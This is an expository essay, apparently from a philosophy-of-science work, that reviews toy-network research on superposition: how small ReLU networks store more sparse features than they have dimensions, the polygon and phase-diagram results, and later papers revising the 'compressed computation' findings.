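They needed a task that requires the hidden ReLU, and chose absolute value, the size of a number without its sign. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. The designers let active features take values between −1 and 1, and used separate matrices for the two steps:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

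y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The designers first trained a network with three features and six neurons to compute absolute values, and it used the obvious solution of two neurons per feature. They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, which is enough for only 20 absolute values at two neurons each. Each neuron served a single feature when features were always active, and also when they were active 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a few neurons served more than one feature, and at 0.1 percent, every neuron served many. Training can therefore produce networks that compute with shared neurons, at least for this function.

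The result mostly concerns the first 20 of the 100 features, which accounted for about 99 percent of the total weight in the loss because importance fell off as 0.8ⁱ. Elhage and colleagues also point out that losses at different levels of sparsity aren't comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task. The losses therefore can't be used to measure how much the network gains from sharing neurons as features become sparser. Measuring that gain would require comparing the network with the best network that doesn't share neurons, at the same level of sparsity.

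The designers also traced the weights of one network in which only a few neurons were shared, and found an arrangement they call asymmetric superposition. The simplest way for a neuron to represent two features is to receive them with weights 1 and −1 and pass its activation to both outputs with weight 1, so each feature interferes with the other equally. In the asymmetric arrangement, the neuron receives the features with weights such as 2 and −½, and passes its activation to their outputs with weights ½ and 2.

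Suppose feature A is 1 and feature B is 0. The neuron's activation is 2, so it adds 1 to A's output, which is correct, and 4 to B's output, which should be zero. If instead A is 0 and B is −1, the activation is ½. The neuron then adds 1 to B's output, which is correct, and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference falls on B. Whenever A would disturb B's output, another neuron strongly lowers that output, pushing it below zero, and the output ReLU then sets it to zero.

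The traced network contained two such pairs of neurons, along with a few weights that the designers could not fully explain. The copying network without a hidden ReLU could not have this arrangement, because its shared matrix forces interference to be equal in both directions.

### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, described a related toy network that did come with a baseline. They wanted to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Their network has 50 ReLU neurons and receives 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. For each feature xᵢ, the target output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection, which language models also have, carries the input around the neurons and adds it to the output, so the neurons should only have to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

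The baseline is a network that uses one neuron for each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The average error on an ignored feature is 1/6, the mean of ReLU(x)² for x between −1 and 1. Half the features have this error, so the average loss per active feature is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss and used combinations of neurons for all 100 features. Braun and colleagues therefore described it as computing more functions than it had neurons. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, but their experiments on this were inconclusive. To avoid confusion, they called the phenomenon "compressed computation".

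Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first posted online in 2025, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Before the input enters this connection, a fixed random matrix spreads the 100 features over 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads them back at the end. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. Each feature therefore comes back with small amounts of the other 99 mixed in. If we write what comes back as x − Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing, the neurons have to supply

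x + ReLU(x) − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx

So the neurons also had to correct the mixing. The mixing allowed a lower loss, although one would expect it to make the task harder. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices with increasingly large entries for M, the loss fell until the typical entry was about 0.03 and then rose again.

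Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether the mixing had helped training find a good way of sharing neurons that would then work without it. If so, the original interpretation could still be defended. They trained a network with the mixing and then continued its training without it. The loss immediately went back to the baseline, so the network hadn't learned a better way of computing the ReLUs.

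The researchers did not fully work out how the mixing helps. The correction makes the target larger along some directions and smaller along others, and the trained neurons worked mostly in the 50 or so directions where it was larger. Neglecting the other directions presumably adds less error than it would without the mixing. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs without error bars, but later work confirmed the main result with ten runs.

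Braun and colleagues had written the code and could inspect every weight, but they still misread what their network was doing. They had put the mixing into the task without recognizing its effect, which others discovered only when they separated the mixing from the ReLUs and removed it. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it has neither a residual connection nor a random matrix to mix the features.

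Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provided the confirmation in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim was an author of all three papers. When the pair removed the residual connection and trained with squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 features about equally well. The baseline's loss, also measured by the fourth power, was 28 times as high. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried also led to sharing.

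A higher exponent in the loss penalizes large errors more. Suppose a network can either have an error of 1 on half its features and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. With squared error, the average losses are 0.5 and 0.64, so ignoring half the features is better. With fourth powers, they are 0.5 and 0.41, so spreading the error across all of them is better.

In the network that shares neurons among features, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by taking the activations that one feature produced and placing them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second feature. This is much better evidence of shared computation than a low loss alone,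 though the outputs are on average only about 80 percent as large as they should be.

The loss function therefore determined whether this network computed in superposition. Its effect depends on the task, though, since the copying networks share dimensions even under squared error, as Shi and colleagues point out.

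## Sweeping sparsity and dimension: what the experiments found

Elhage and colleagues did most of their experiments on the copying network without a hidden ReLU. They ran sweeps, training the network repeatedly while changing one setting in steps. Usually they changed the sparsity S and looked at which features the trained network stored and in which directions.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

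In the first sweep, the network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, and importance fell as 0.7ⁱ. The first feature therefore counted almost 900 times as much in the loss as the last, and the first five had 83 percent of the total weight. A network that stored only those five would do fairly well, but it could still gain by storing more.

The entries of W are hard to read directly, because they change when all the directions rotate together. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted WᵀW, which stays the same under rotation, and computed two numbers for each feature. One is the length of its direction, ‖Wᵢ‖, which is about 1 if the network stores the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The other measures how much the rest of the features overlap with it:

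Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature i itself does.

As expected, the linear network stored only the five most important features, at right angles, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, it stored more than five in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, while the most important ones kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, all the stored features overlapped with others.

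At first the overlapping features formed antipodal pairs, meaning two features that point in exactly opposite directions. This arrangement lets "King" and "music" share a single number. Other arrangements appeared as the network stored more features.

In a smaller network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the way features were stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. At a sparsity of 0.8, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs and left out the least important. At 0.9, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

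In a pentagon, the negative bias reduces false readings between neighbors but also lowers the correct readings. Trained networks made up for this by lengthening the directions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that when features are so sparse that only one is ever active at a time, the best length for each direction is 1.17 and the best value for each bias is −0.28. A feature with value 0.8 then produces a reading of 0.81 on its own output and 0.06 on each neighbor's.

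Elhage and colleagues repeated the first sweep with 80 features and 20 dimensions, and the result looked like an enlarged version of the original. They also made importance fall off more slowly, as 0.9ⁱ, because under the old rule the last feature would have had less than a trillionth of the first one's weight. The pattern survived a fourfold increase in size, but both networks had four features per dimension, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when that ratio changes.

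Several outside researchers, including Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, reproduced these plots. Readers can repeat the sweep on an interactive web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*. There they can switch the output between linear and ReLU and set how often features are active, from always to one time in a thousand.

### Fractions of a dimension

In these sweeps the features differed in importance, which makes it hard to tell how much of an arrangement is due to sparsity alone. For the next sweep, Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same importance and used 400 features with 30 dimensions. They summarized each trained network with one number, the dimensions per stored feature:

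D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

The denominator is the sum of the squares of all the entries in W, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the features' directions. A direction's length is about 1 if the feature is stored and about 0 if it isn't, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features.

As features became rarer, the network stored more of them and D* fell, but it levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2, where the plateau covered a wide range of sparsity. On that second plateau the network stored about 60 of the 400 features and left out the rest, although all were equally common and equally important. According to Elhage and colleagues, the number of features hardly affects D* as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored.

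D* is an average over the whole network, so it can't show whether all the stored features get the same amount of space. The researchers therefore defined a dimensionality for each feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum now includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction.

In an antipodal pair, the two directions are 1 and −1 along the same line. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.

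In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature is 72 degrees from two others and 144 degrees from the remaining two. The cosines of these angles are about 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are about 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is therefore 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, and the dimensionality is 1/2.5, or 2/5. Lengthening all five directions equally doesn't change this, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. At 2/5 of a dimension each, the five features use both of the available dimensions.

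When the researchers plotted the dimensionality of every feature at each level of sparsity, the points clustered at a few fractions. Apart from features that the network had left out, which have a dimensionality of 0, the clusters corresponded to these shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
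| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is like a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. Elhage and colleagues think there would also be a cluster at 1, for features with a dimension of their own. That cluster is missing because, when features are always active and equally important, training does not favor directions that line up with individual features.

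Some shapes that one might expect produced no cluster of their own. Five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. The triangle lies in a plane and the other two points lie on a line perpendicular to it, so the two groups don't interfere. Each feature in the triangle therefore has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each of the other two has 1/2, rather than the 3/5 each would have if all five shared the space equally. The 30-dimensional networks seem to consist largely of small groups like these, at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this arrangement keeps the loss down by limiting how many features can interfere at once.

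The fractions alone don't establish the shapes. For example, 60 equal-length directions can fill 30 dimensions evenly with no two of them opposite, and each feature would still have a dimensionality of 1/2. To identify the shapes, the researchers drew a graph for a few of the networks, linking any two features whose directions were not at right angles.

They also noticed that the dimensionalities in a network add up to m when the features are packed efficiently. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) checked this over a much wider range of settings in *Spectral Superposition*. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The total was close to m throughout, deviating slightly when features were very sparse.

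Ivanov and colleagues also proved that if the total is exactly m, the features must form groups that don't interfere with one another, with each group filling its own space evenly. All the shapes in the table meet this condition, but many less regular arrangements do too, so the proof doesn't explain why training produces a pentagon in particular.

### Making one feature rarer

Features of real text are unlikely to be equally common. To see what a small difference in frequency does, Elhage and colleagues returned to five features in two dimensions, this time making the features equally important. When each feature was active 5 percent of the time, the network stored them as a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed how often one feature was active, keeping the other four at 5 percent.

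The other features' directions moved away from that feature when it was more common than they were, and closer to it when it was rarer. They shifted gradually until the feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, or active about 2 percent of the time. At that point the pentagon collapsed, and the network dropped the rare feature and stored the other four as two antipodal pairs.

The collapse is sudden even though the loss changes smoothly. Leaving out a feature adds less to the loss the rarer the feature is, and the four remaining features no longer cause false readings on one another when only one of them is active. The losses of the two arrangements therefore follow different curves as the feature becomes rarer, and the best arrangement switches where the curves cross.

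The researchers could plot both curves because training often ended in the worse arrangement. They found two-dimensional networks much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, and they got clean results only by training each network several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss.

### What choosing the best run does

Elhage and colleagues selected runs differently across experiments. For a diagram of two features sharing one dimension, they trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest, so the diagram reflects ordinary runs fairly well. For the pentagon, they kept only the best of several runs, and for the copying network with a hidden ReLU, they kept the best of 1,000.

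Keeping the best run is a sensible way to look for the arrangement with the lowest loss, but it doesn't measure how often training produces that arrangement. If only one run in a hundred ends in it, a researcher who trains 1,000 networks and shows only the best will still almost certainly show that arrangement. Elhage and colleagues report, however, that typical solutions in the network with the hidden ReLU were often similar to the best ones.

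A company that trains a large language model doesn't train a thousand copies and keep the best, so extrapolating to what its network is likely to contain requires evidence about typical runs.

Chen and colleagues studied training in networks with two dimensions and six features, with one feature active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero and training can stall. In their training runs, the loss stayed almost level while the network was near one of these arrangements, then dropped suddenly as it moved to another.

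A hexagon, which stores all six features, has a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves one feature out. Most of the pentagon's loss comes from the missing feature. That feature is active in a sixth of the inputs, and its squared value averages 1/3 when it is active, so ignoring it adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. Always outputting the missing feature's average value lowers the pentagon's total loss to 0.062, which is still higher than the hexagon's.

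Chen and colleagues saw networks go from four stored features to five and then start outputting the average value of the sixth, but they never saw a network go from a pentagon to a hexagon during training. They note that this change may still be possible but very unlikely at any given step, and that a region of high loss between two arrangements can keep training from moving between them. They also started many of the runs close to a four-feature arrangement to see as many changes as possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often a network with an ordinary random start ends up as a hexagon.

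Elhage and colleagues remarked in a caption that networks won't embed six independent features as a hexagon. A hexagon may not be the best arrangement at the sparsity they used. But training can fail to reach a hexagon even when it is the better arrangement, so not seeing one is weak evidence that it has a higher loss.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a similar problem in the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Near a switch between arrangements, training can reach the best solution from a much smaller range of starting points than it can reach a worse one. Training more networks would help, but even the best of many runs might not be the best possible. With a mathematical bound on the loss, researchers can tell how much room for improvement is left. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and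 lower bounds for networks of this kind, and the bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

The original paper had already reported sudden changes during training. Elhage and colleagues picked a network with many features that all ended up in antipodal pairs, and followed each feature's dimensionality over time. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. They suspected that the seemingly smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these, but did not test a larger network.

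### Which results were surprising

The linear network behaved as Elhage and colleagues expected. They had set out to test whether a network with a ReLU could store more features, but called it surprising that a single ReLU made such a difference. They had not anticipated the plateaus or the polygons. Some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true", and they thought there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their toy network. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry and the jumps during training.

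The outside replications reassured the original researchers that the results didn't come from a bug in their code. But the replications repeated the same experiments on the same kind of network, so they can't show whether the shapes would appear in a different kind.

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, later looked at when the shapes appear most clearly. The structure was often cleaner when more features shared the same dimensions, especially at high sparsity, and longer training also seemed to help. The number of features therefore affects how neatly they fall into polygons and polyhedra, even though it has little effect on D*.

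*Emergent phases of superposition* gives more reason to doubt that the shapes matter in large networks. The experiments kept the same architecture but used 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and the other with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were alike. Wider networks stored more features, until every feature had a direction of appreciable length. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, and the number of features per dimension was highest near the width at which the last features were added.

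The number of dimensions needed to store all n features grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, though the true threshold may differ by a constant factor. Beyond the threshold, every feature is already stored, so extra dimensions only reduce interference, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

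The threshold also depends on how evenly the features occur. When some features were more common than others and dimensions were scarce, the common ones were more likely to get a direction. The network needed more dimensions before it stored the rarest.

In this account, pairs and polygons occur in small systems, with few dimensions and few active features. When there are many of both, each feature receives a little interference from many others. The researchers treated that interference as random noise and ignored the exact arrangement of the directions. Their predictions of how many features the trained networks would store were close to the actual numbers.

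## Explaining the sweep with a simpler model

A sweep shows which arrangement of features a network ends up with at each setting, but not why that arrangement has a lower loss than the alternatives. To find out, Elhage and colleagues analyzed a case small enough to solve by hand, which they called a "toy model of the toy model". It has two features and one dimension. Instead of training it, the researcher picks the weights and calculates the average loss.

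The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which for now is at most 1. Each is independently active with probability p, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues compare three sets of weights. W = [1, 0] gives the dimension to the first feature, W = [0, 1] gives it to the second, and W = [1, −1] stores both in opposite directions. Because I is at most 1, W = [0, 1] is never better than W = [1, 0], which leaves two arrangements to compare.

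### Ignoring a feature or sharing the dimension

With W = [1, 0], the network copies the first feature perfectly but knows nothing about the second. The best it can do is always output the second feature's average, p/2. The loss is then I times the feature's variance, which is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the square of the feature averages p/3, and the loss is

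L(ignore) = I(p/3 − p²/4)

With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are correct if at most one feature is active. If the features are 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4. Whenever both features are active, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

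L(share) = (1 + I)p²/6

The two losses are equal at

p = 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equally important features, sharing gives a lower loss than ignoring one feature when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 from ignoring one feature and 0.003 from sharing. At p = 0.8, it is about 0.107 from ignoring and 0.213 from sharing. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16, because it can add error to the important feature and only slightly reduces the loss from the other.

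For rare features, the loss from ignoring one is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². Sharing therefore gives a lower loss if the features are rare enough, however unimportant the second feature is.

The same holds for the on-or-off features considered earlier, although their crossover was at p = 1/2. It would be at 1/3 if the network output the ignored feature's average, as it does here. These arbitrary choices therefore change where the crossover is, but not whether there is one. A researcher could find each crossover by training networks, but would need the calculation to see why it exists.

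### The phase diagram

When the second feature is more important, the alternative to sharing is to ignore the first, and the crossover becomes p = 4/(5 + 2I). On a chart of importance against activity, sharing therefore lies below a boundary that peaks at p = 4/7 when the features are equally important and falls to p = 0.16 when one is ten times as important as the other. Above the boundary, the more important feature gets the dimension. This kind of chart is called a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

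Elhage and colleagues made a second phase diagram by training networks. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the activity from 1 down to 0.01, trained ten networks at each point, and recorded whether the second feature was missing, shared the dimension or had it to itself. In both diagrams, the features share the dimension only when they are sparse, and the switch is abrupt. In the calculation, it is abrupt because the lowest available loss passes from one curve to another. For equally important features, this happens as p rises past 4/7, where the slope of the lowest loss drops from about 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The pentagon's collapse into two pairs is another example.

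The two diagrams differ near the point where the three regions meet, where the trained one is blurry. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature network exactly, leaving out the bias but letting the weights take any value. He found that the best weights shift gradually as sparsity changes, which accounts for the blur. *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) works out the same case for equally important features. The best shared weights are slightly larger in magnitude than 1 and −1, by less than 1 percent at p = 0.1 and by about 6 percent near the crossover, which moves from 0.571 to 0.582.

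Gerraty's calculation also uses a different competing arrangement, in which both weights are 1/√2, so the network stores the sum of the two features and outputs their average for each. McGrath had found this arrangement too and called it "confused". Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from ignoring one feature and outputting its mean. The features are independent and equally variable, so a single linear reading leaves the same variance unexplained either way. This is why the two crossovers are so close. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this could be a solution without correlated features.

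The location of the crossover depends heavily on the bias. Elhage and colleagues define their arrangements by the weights and leave the exact losses to accompanying code, so the formulas above assume that the network can use a bias when it ignores a feature but not when it shares. If the network has to output zero for the ignored feature instead of the feature's average, the crossover is 2I/(1 + I). For equally important features this is 1, so sharing is better at every activity below that.

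A bias also helps the sharing network. At p = 0.8, weights of about 0.71 and −0.71 with biases of 0.4 reduce its loss from 0.213 to about 0.1063, just below the 0.1067 for ignoring a feature. With a bias of p/2, the same weights give a lower loss than ignoring a feature whenever the two features are equally important and their activity is below 1. Without the ReLU, the two losses would be equal. Features are never negative, so the ReLU reduces the sharing network's error by raising negative outputs to zero. Trained networks have biases, so the simple calculation explains the overall shape of their phase diagram but isn't reliable for the exact boundary near equal importance.

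Elhage and colleagues made the same comparison for three features in two dimensions. Under the assumptions used above, an antipodal pair adds p²/6 times the combined importance of its two features to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the two least important features form the pair. This fits the first sweep, in which the less important features began to overlap while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. But they left out the triangle, in which all three features share both dimensions, and trained networks do form triangles. Such a calculation can compare only the arrangements someone thought to include, so training and theory are useful checks on each other.

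### Feature benefit and interference

For larger networks there are too many arrangements to list, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the terms of the loss instead. They started with a network without a ReLU. Adapting earlier work on linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, they wrote its loss, up to constants, as

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

They called the effect described by the first sum feature benefit. That sum shrinks as the network stores features at full length. The second sum is interference, which grows as directions overlap. For two equally important features in one dimension, with weights w₁ and w₂, the whole expression simplifies to

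1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)²

The linear network's loss can't fall below 1, which is the loss from storing one feature and ignoring the other. No matter how the network divides the dimension between the two features, interference cancels whatever it gains from the second.

To see what the ReLU changes, they grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ is the sum of the losses over every choice of k active features. In the two-feature case, sharing without a bias makes L₀ and L₁ zero, so only the p² term remains.

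When features are very rare, the first two terms matter most. L₀ only penalizes positive biases, which produce outputs when nothing is active. The interesting term is L₁. If the active feature has the value 1, it becomes

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The same two effects appear, but the interference now passes through a ReLU, which sets any negative reading of an inactive feature to zero. When only one feature is active, negative interference (between directions more than 90 degrees apart) therefore causes no error, while positive interference does unless a negative bias cancels it.

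When more than one feature is active, negative interference causes errors again. If three features are at 120 degrees to one another and two of them are active at 0.8 and 0.6, each loses half the other's value, so the network outputs 0.5 and 0.2. The output for the inactive third feature is still correctly zero.

How well L₁ describes a network depends on how many features are active at once. With five features that are each active 5 percent of the time, about 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have one and 2 percent have more. With 400 features active at the same rate, about 20 are active at a time, and inputs with just one are extremely rare. L₁ can still be informative if the features form small groups at right angles to one another, because only features in the same group interfere.

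### Points on a sphere

The formula for L₁ reminded Elhage and colleagues of the Thomson problem, which is to arrange equal electric charges on the surface of a sphere so that their energy is as low as possible. Suppose that all features are equally important, that the network stores a fixed number of them at length 1 and the rest not at all, and that the biases are zero. The feature benefit is then constant, so the network can lower L₁ only by moving the stored features' directions, which are points on a sphere, to reduce interference.

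The analogy helps to explain why the sweeps produced these shapes. Four charges on a sphere form a tetrahedron. Eight form a square antiprism rather than the more familiar cube, and the same shape appeared in the networks. Elhage and colleagues took this as a clue to the connection, since the square antiprism is best known as a solution to this kind of problem. The networks had 30 dimensions and the original problem has three, but groups of features at right angles to each other can each behave like a separate, smaller problem.

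Unlike electric charges, which repel each other at any distance, two features stop interfering in L₁ once they are 90 degrees apart. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees from one another, and the only way to fit 2m is in m antipodal pairs. A network can therefore store two features per dimension without interference in L₁, but the next feature must interfere positively with another. This probably helps explain why the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1/2 over such a wide range of sparsity.

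Often L₁ doesn't single out one arrangement. For example, four features in three dimensions have no interference in L₁ if they form a tetrahedron, or if two form an antipodal pair and the other two each have their own dimension. The choice between these arrangements must depend on other parts of the loss, so researchers can use the Thomson problem to guess which shapes are likely, but not to derive them.

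### Dimensions as a budget

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, published later in 2022, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues treated the dimensions as a limited resource that a network divides among its features. They call a feature's share its capacity, which is the same quantity as the dimensionality Dᵢ. Each share is between 0 and 1, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

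The allocation depends on how much a little more capacity would benefit each feature. If returns diminish, the network should spread capacity until a little more would bring the same benefit for every feature that gets part of a dimension. If returns increase, it should concentrate capacity, so each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. Even with diminishing returns, a feature can be important enough that it should get a whole dimension, or unimportant enough that it should get none.

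To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that is easier to solve than the copying network. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is a feature's importance, and it has too few neurons to square each feature separately. The features average zero and have a variance of 1. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

This is again a tradeoff between feature benefit and interference, but sparsity now appears explicitly through the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values, so rarer features have a larger k, and their benefit outweighs the interference by more.

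Returns diminish when the kurtosis k is greater than 3, its value for a normal distribution. With two equally important features and one neuron, ignoring one feature gives a loss of k − 1, and sharing the neuron equally gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is lower exactly when k is greater than 3. For features that are usually zero and otherwise uniform around zero, k = 9/(5p), so sharing is better when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, for example, the loss is 17 with one feature ignored and about 3.6 with sharing. The threshold of 0.6 is close to the copying network's 4/7, but the tasks and data differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

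The theory also predicts how important a feature must be to get its own dimension. With six features, three neurons and p = 0.1, a feature shares a dimension if its importance is between about 0.18 and 2.1 times that of the others. Below this range the network does not represent the feature, and above it the feature has a dimension to itself. Even for extremely rare features, the upper limit is only 2.5.

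This prediction doesn't carry over to the copying network. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that it kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others. It also had a large region where a feature's share stayed close to 1/2, whereas in their own network the share changed smoothly. The budget argument applies to both networks, but the value of extra capacity depends on the task and the activation function, so exact results for one toy network can be wrong for another.

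### What follows if the network uses its whole budget

Scherlis and colleagues proved that a network using its whole budget stores its features in groups that don't interfere. Ivanov and colleagues proved this again in 2026 by a different route, which also shows how to read the groups from the weights. They use the matrix F = WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per hidden dimension. Renumbering the features doesn't change F. F stretches each direction in the hidden space by an amount that depends on the total squared feature length along it. An eigenspace is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor λ without turning them.

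For example, take a triangle of features in a plane and an antipodal pair on a line at right angles to it, all with length 1. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the line by 2. A feature that lies within one eigenspace has dimensionality

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ

This gives 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair. A pentagon has λ = 5/2, which gives 2/5. Features of length 1 that fill their spaces evenly should therefore produce the fractions found in the sweep.

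The proof relies on a ceiling for each feature's dimensionality. The ceilings add up to m, so if the dimensionalities also add up to m, every feature must be at its ceiling. A feature reaches its ceiling only if it lies entirely within one eigenspace. Suppose a feature of length 1 had half its squared length in the triangle's plane and half on the pair's line. Its dimensionality would be 1 divided by the average of 3/2 and 2, or about 0.571. Its ceiling would be the average of 2/3 and 1/2, or about 0.583, so some capacity would be wasted.

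This explanation assumes that the network uses its whole budget. Ivanov and colleagues found this nearly true in their sweep, but did not derive it from the loss. Where the totals fell slightly short of the budget, a few features spread over several eigenspaces. In the network Scherlis and colleagues studied, the assumption does follow from the loss, because more capacity always helps. Ivanov and colleagues also only hypothesize that the arrangements remain stable during training, and they have verified full use of the budget only in toy networks.

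Even with the assumption, the theory rarely determines the exact shape. One exception is a group with one more feature than dimensions, such as a pair, a triangle or a tetrahedron, which must be regular if the features are equally long. For larger groups, a researcher needs more information about the angles between features.

### The same comparison in large networks

*Emergent phases of superposition* returns to the comparison between ignoring a feature and storing it, now with thousands of features. Active features there take values between 0 and 2, so leaving one out costs 4p/3 − p², four times the cost in the two-feature case because the values are twice as large. The cost of storing a feature now comes from many small overlaps, which the theory treats as random noise. With every feature stored, the cost per feature is roughly proportional to

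(p²n/m) log(1/p)

For rare features, the loss from leaving one out is again proportional to p, while the loss from storing one is proportional to p², apart from the logarithm, and falls as the network gets wider. The two are of the same order of magnitude at about E log(n/E) dimensions, where E = pn, which is the threshold for storing every feature. As expected, doubling the number of active features in the trained networks roughly doubled the total loss below the threshold and raised it almost fourfold well above the threshold.

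The threshold has the same form as a known limit from compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues had already used such limits to argue that, at a fixed activity, the number of features a network can recover grows only in proportion to its dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimensions, but adding features also means that more are active at once, which offsets that growth. This fits their finding that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of stored features. Related results, such as the bounds in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), show how many dimensions are enough when feature directions are random, but not which solutions training finds.

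With two features and fixed weights, the best arrangement changes all at once. In a large network, however, each feature left out slightly reduces the noise on the others, so the best choice can be to store only some of the features, and the number stored rises gradually with width.

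## Does the account describe this practice?

Knuuttila published her five characteristics of models in 2011, more than a decade before the first toy networks for studying superposition, so she can't have tailored the list to fit them. Comparing each characteristic with an episode from the research is therefore a reasonable test of how far her account extends.

### Five characteristics, five episodes

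In their first 20-feature sweep, Elhage and colleagues found it hard to isolate what was going on, because many features changed at once and might have been affecting one another. They therefore trained networks with two features and one dimension, and varied only the features' activity and relative importance. These networks are even less like a language model than the 20-feature ones, but they made it much clearer when features share a dimension. This is a good fit with constrained design, in which modelers leave things out to make a question answerable.

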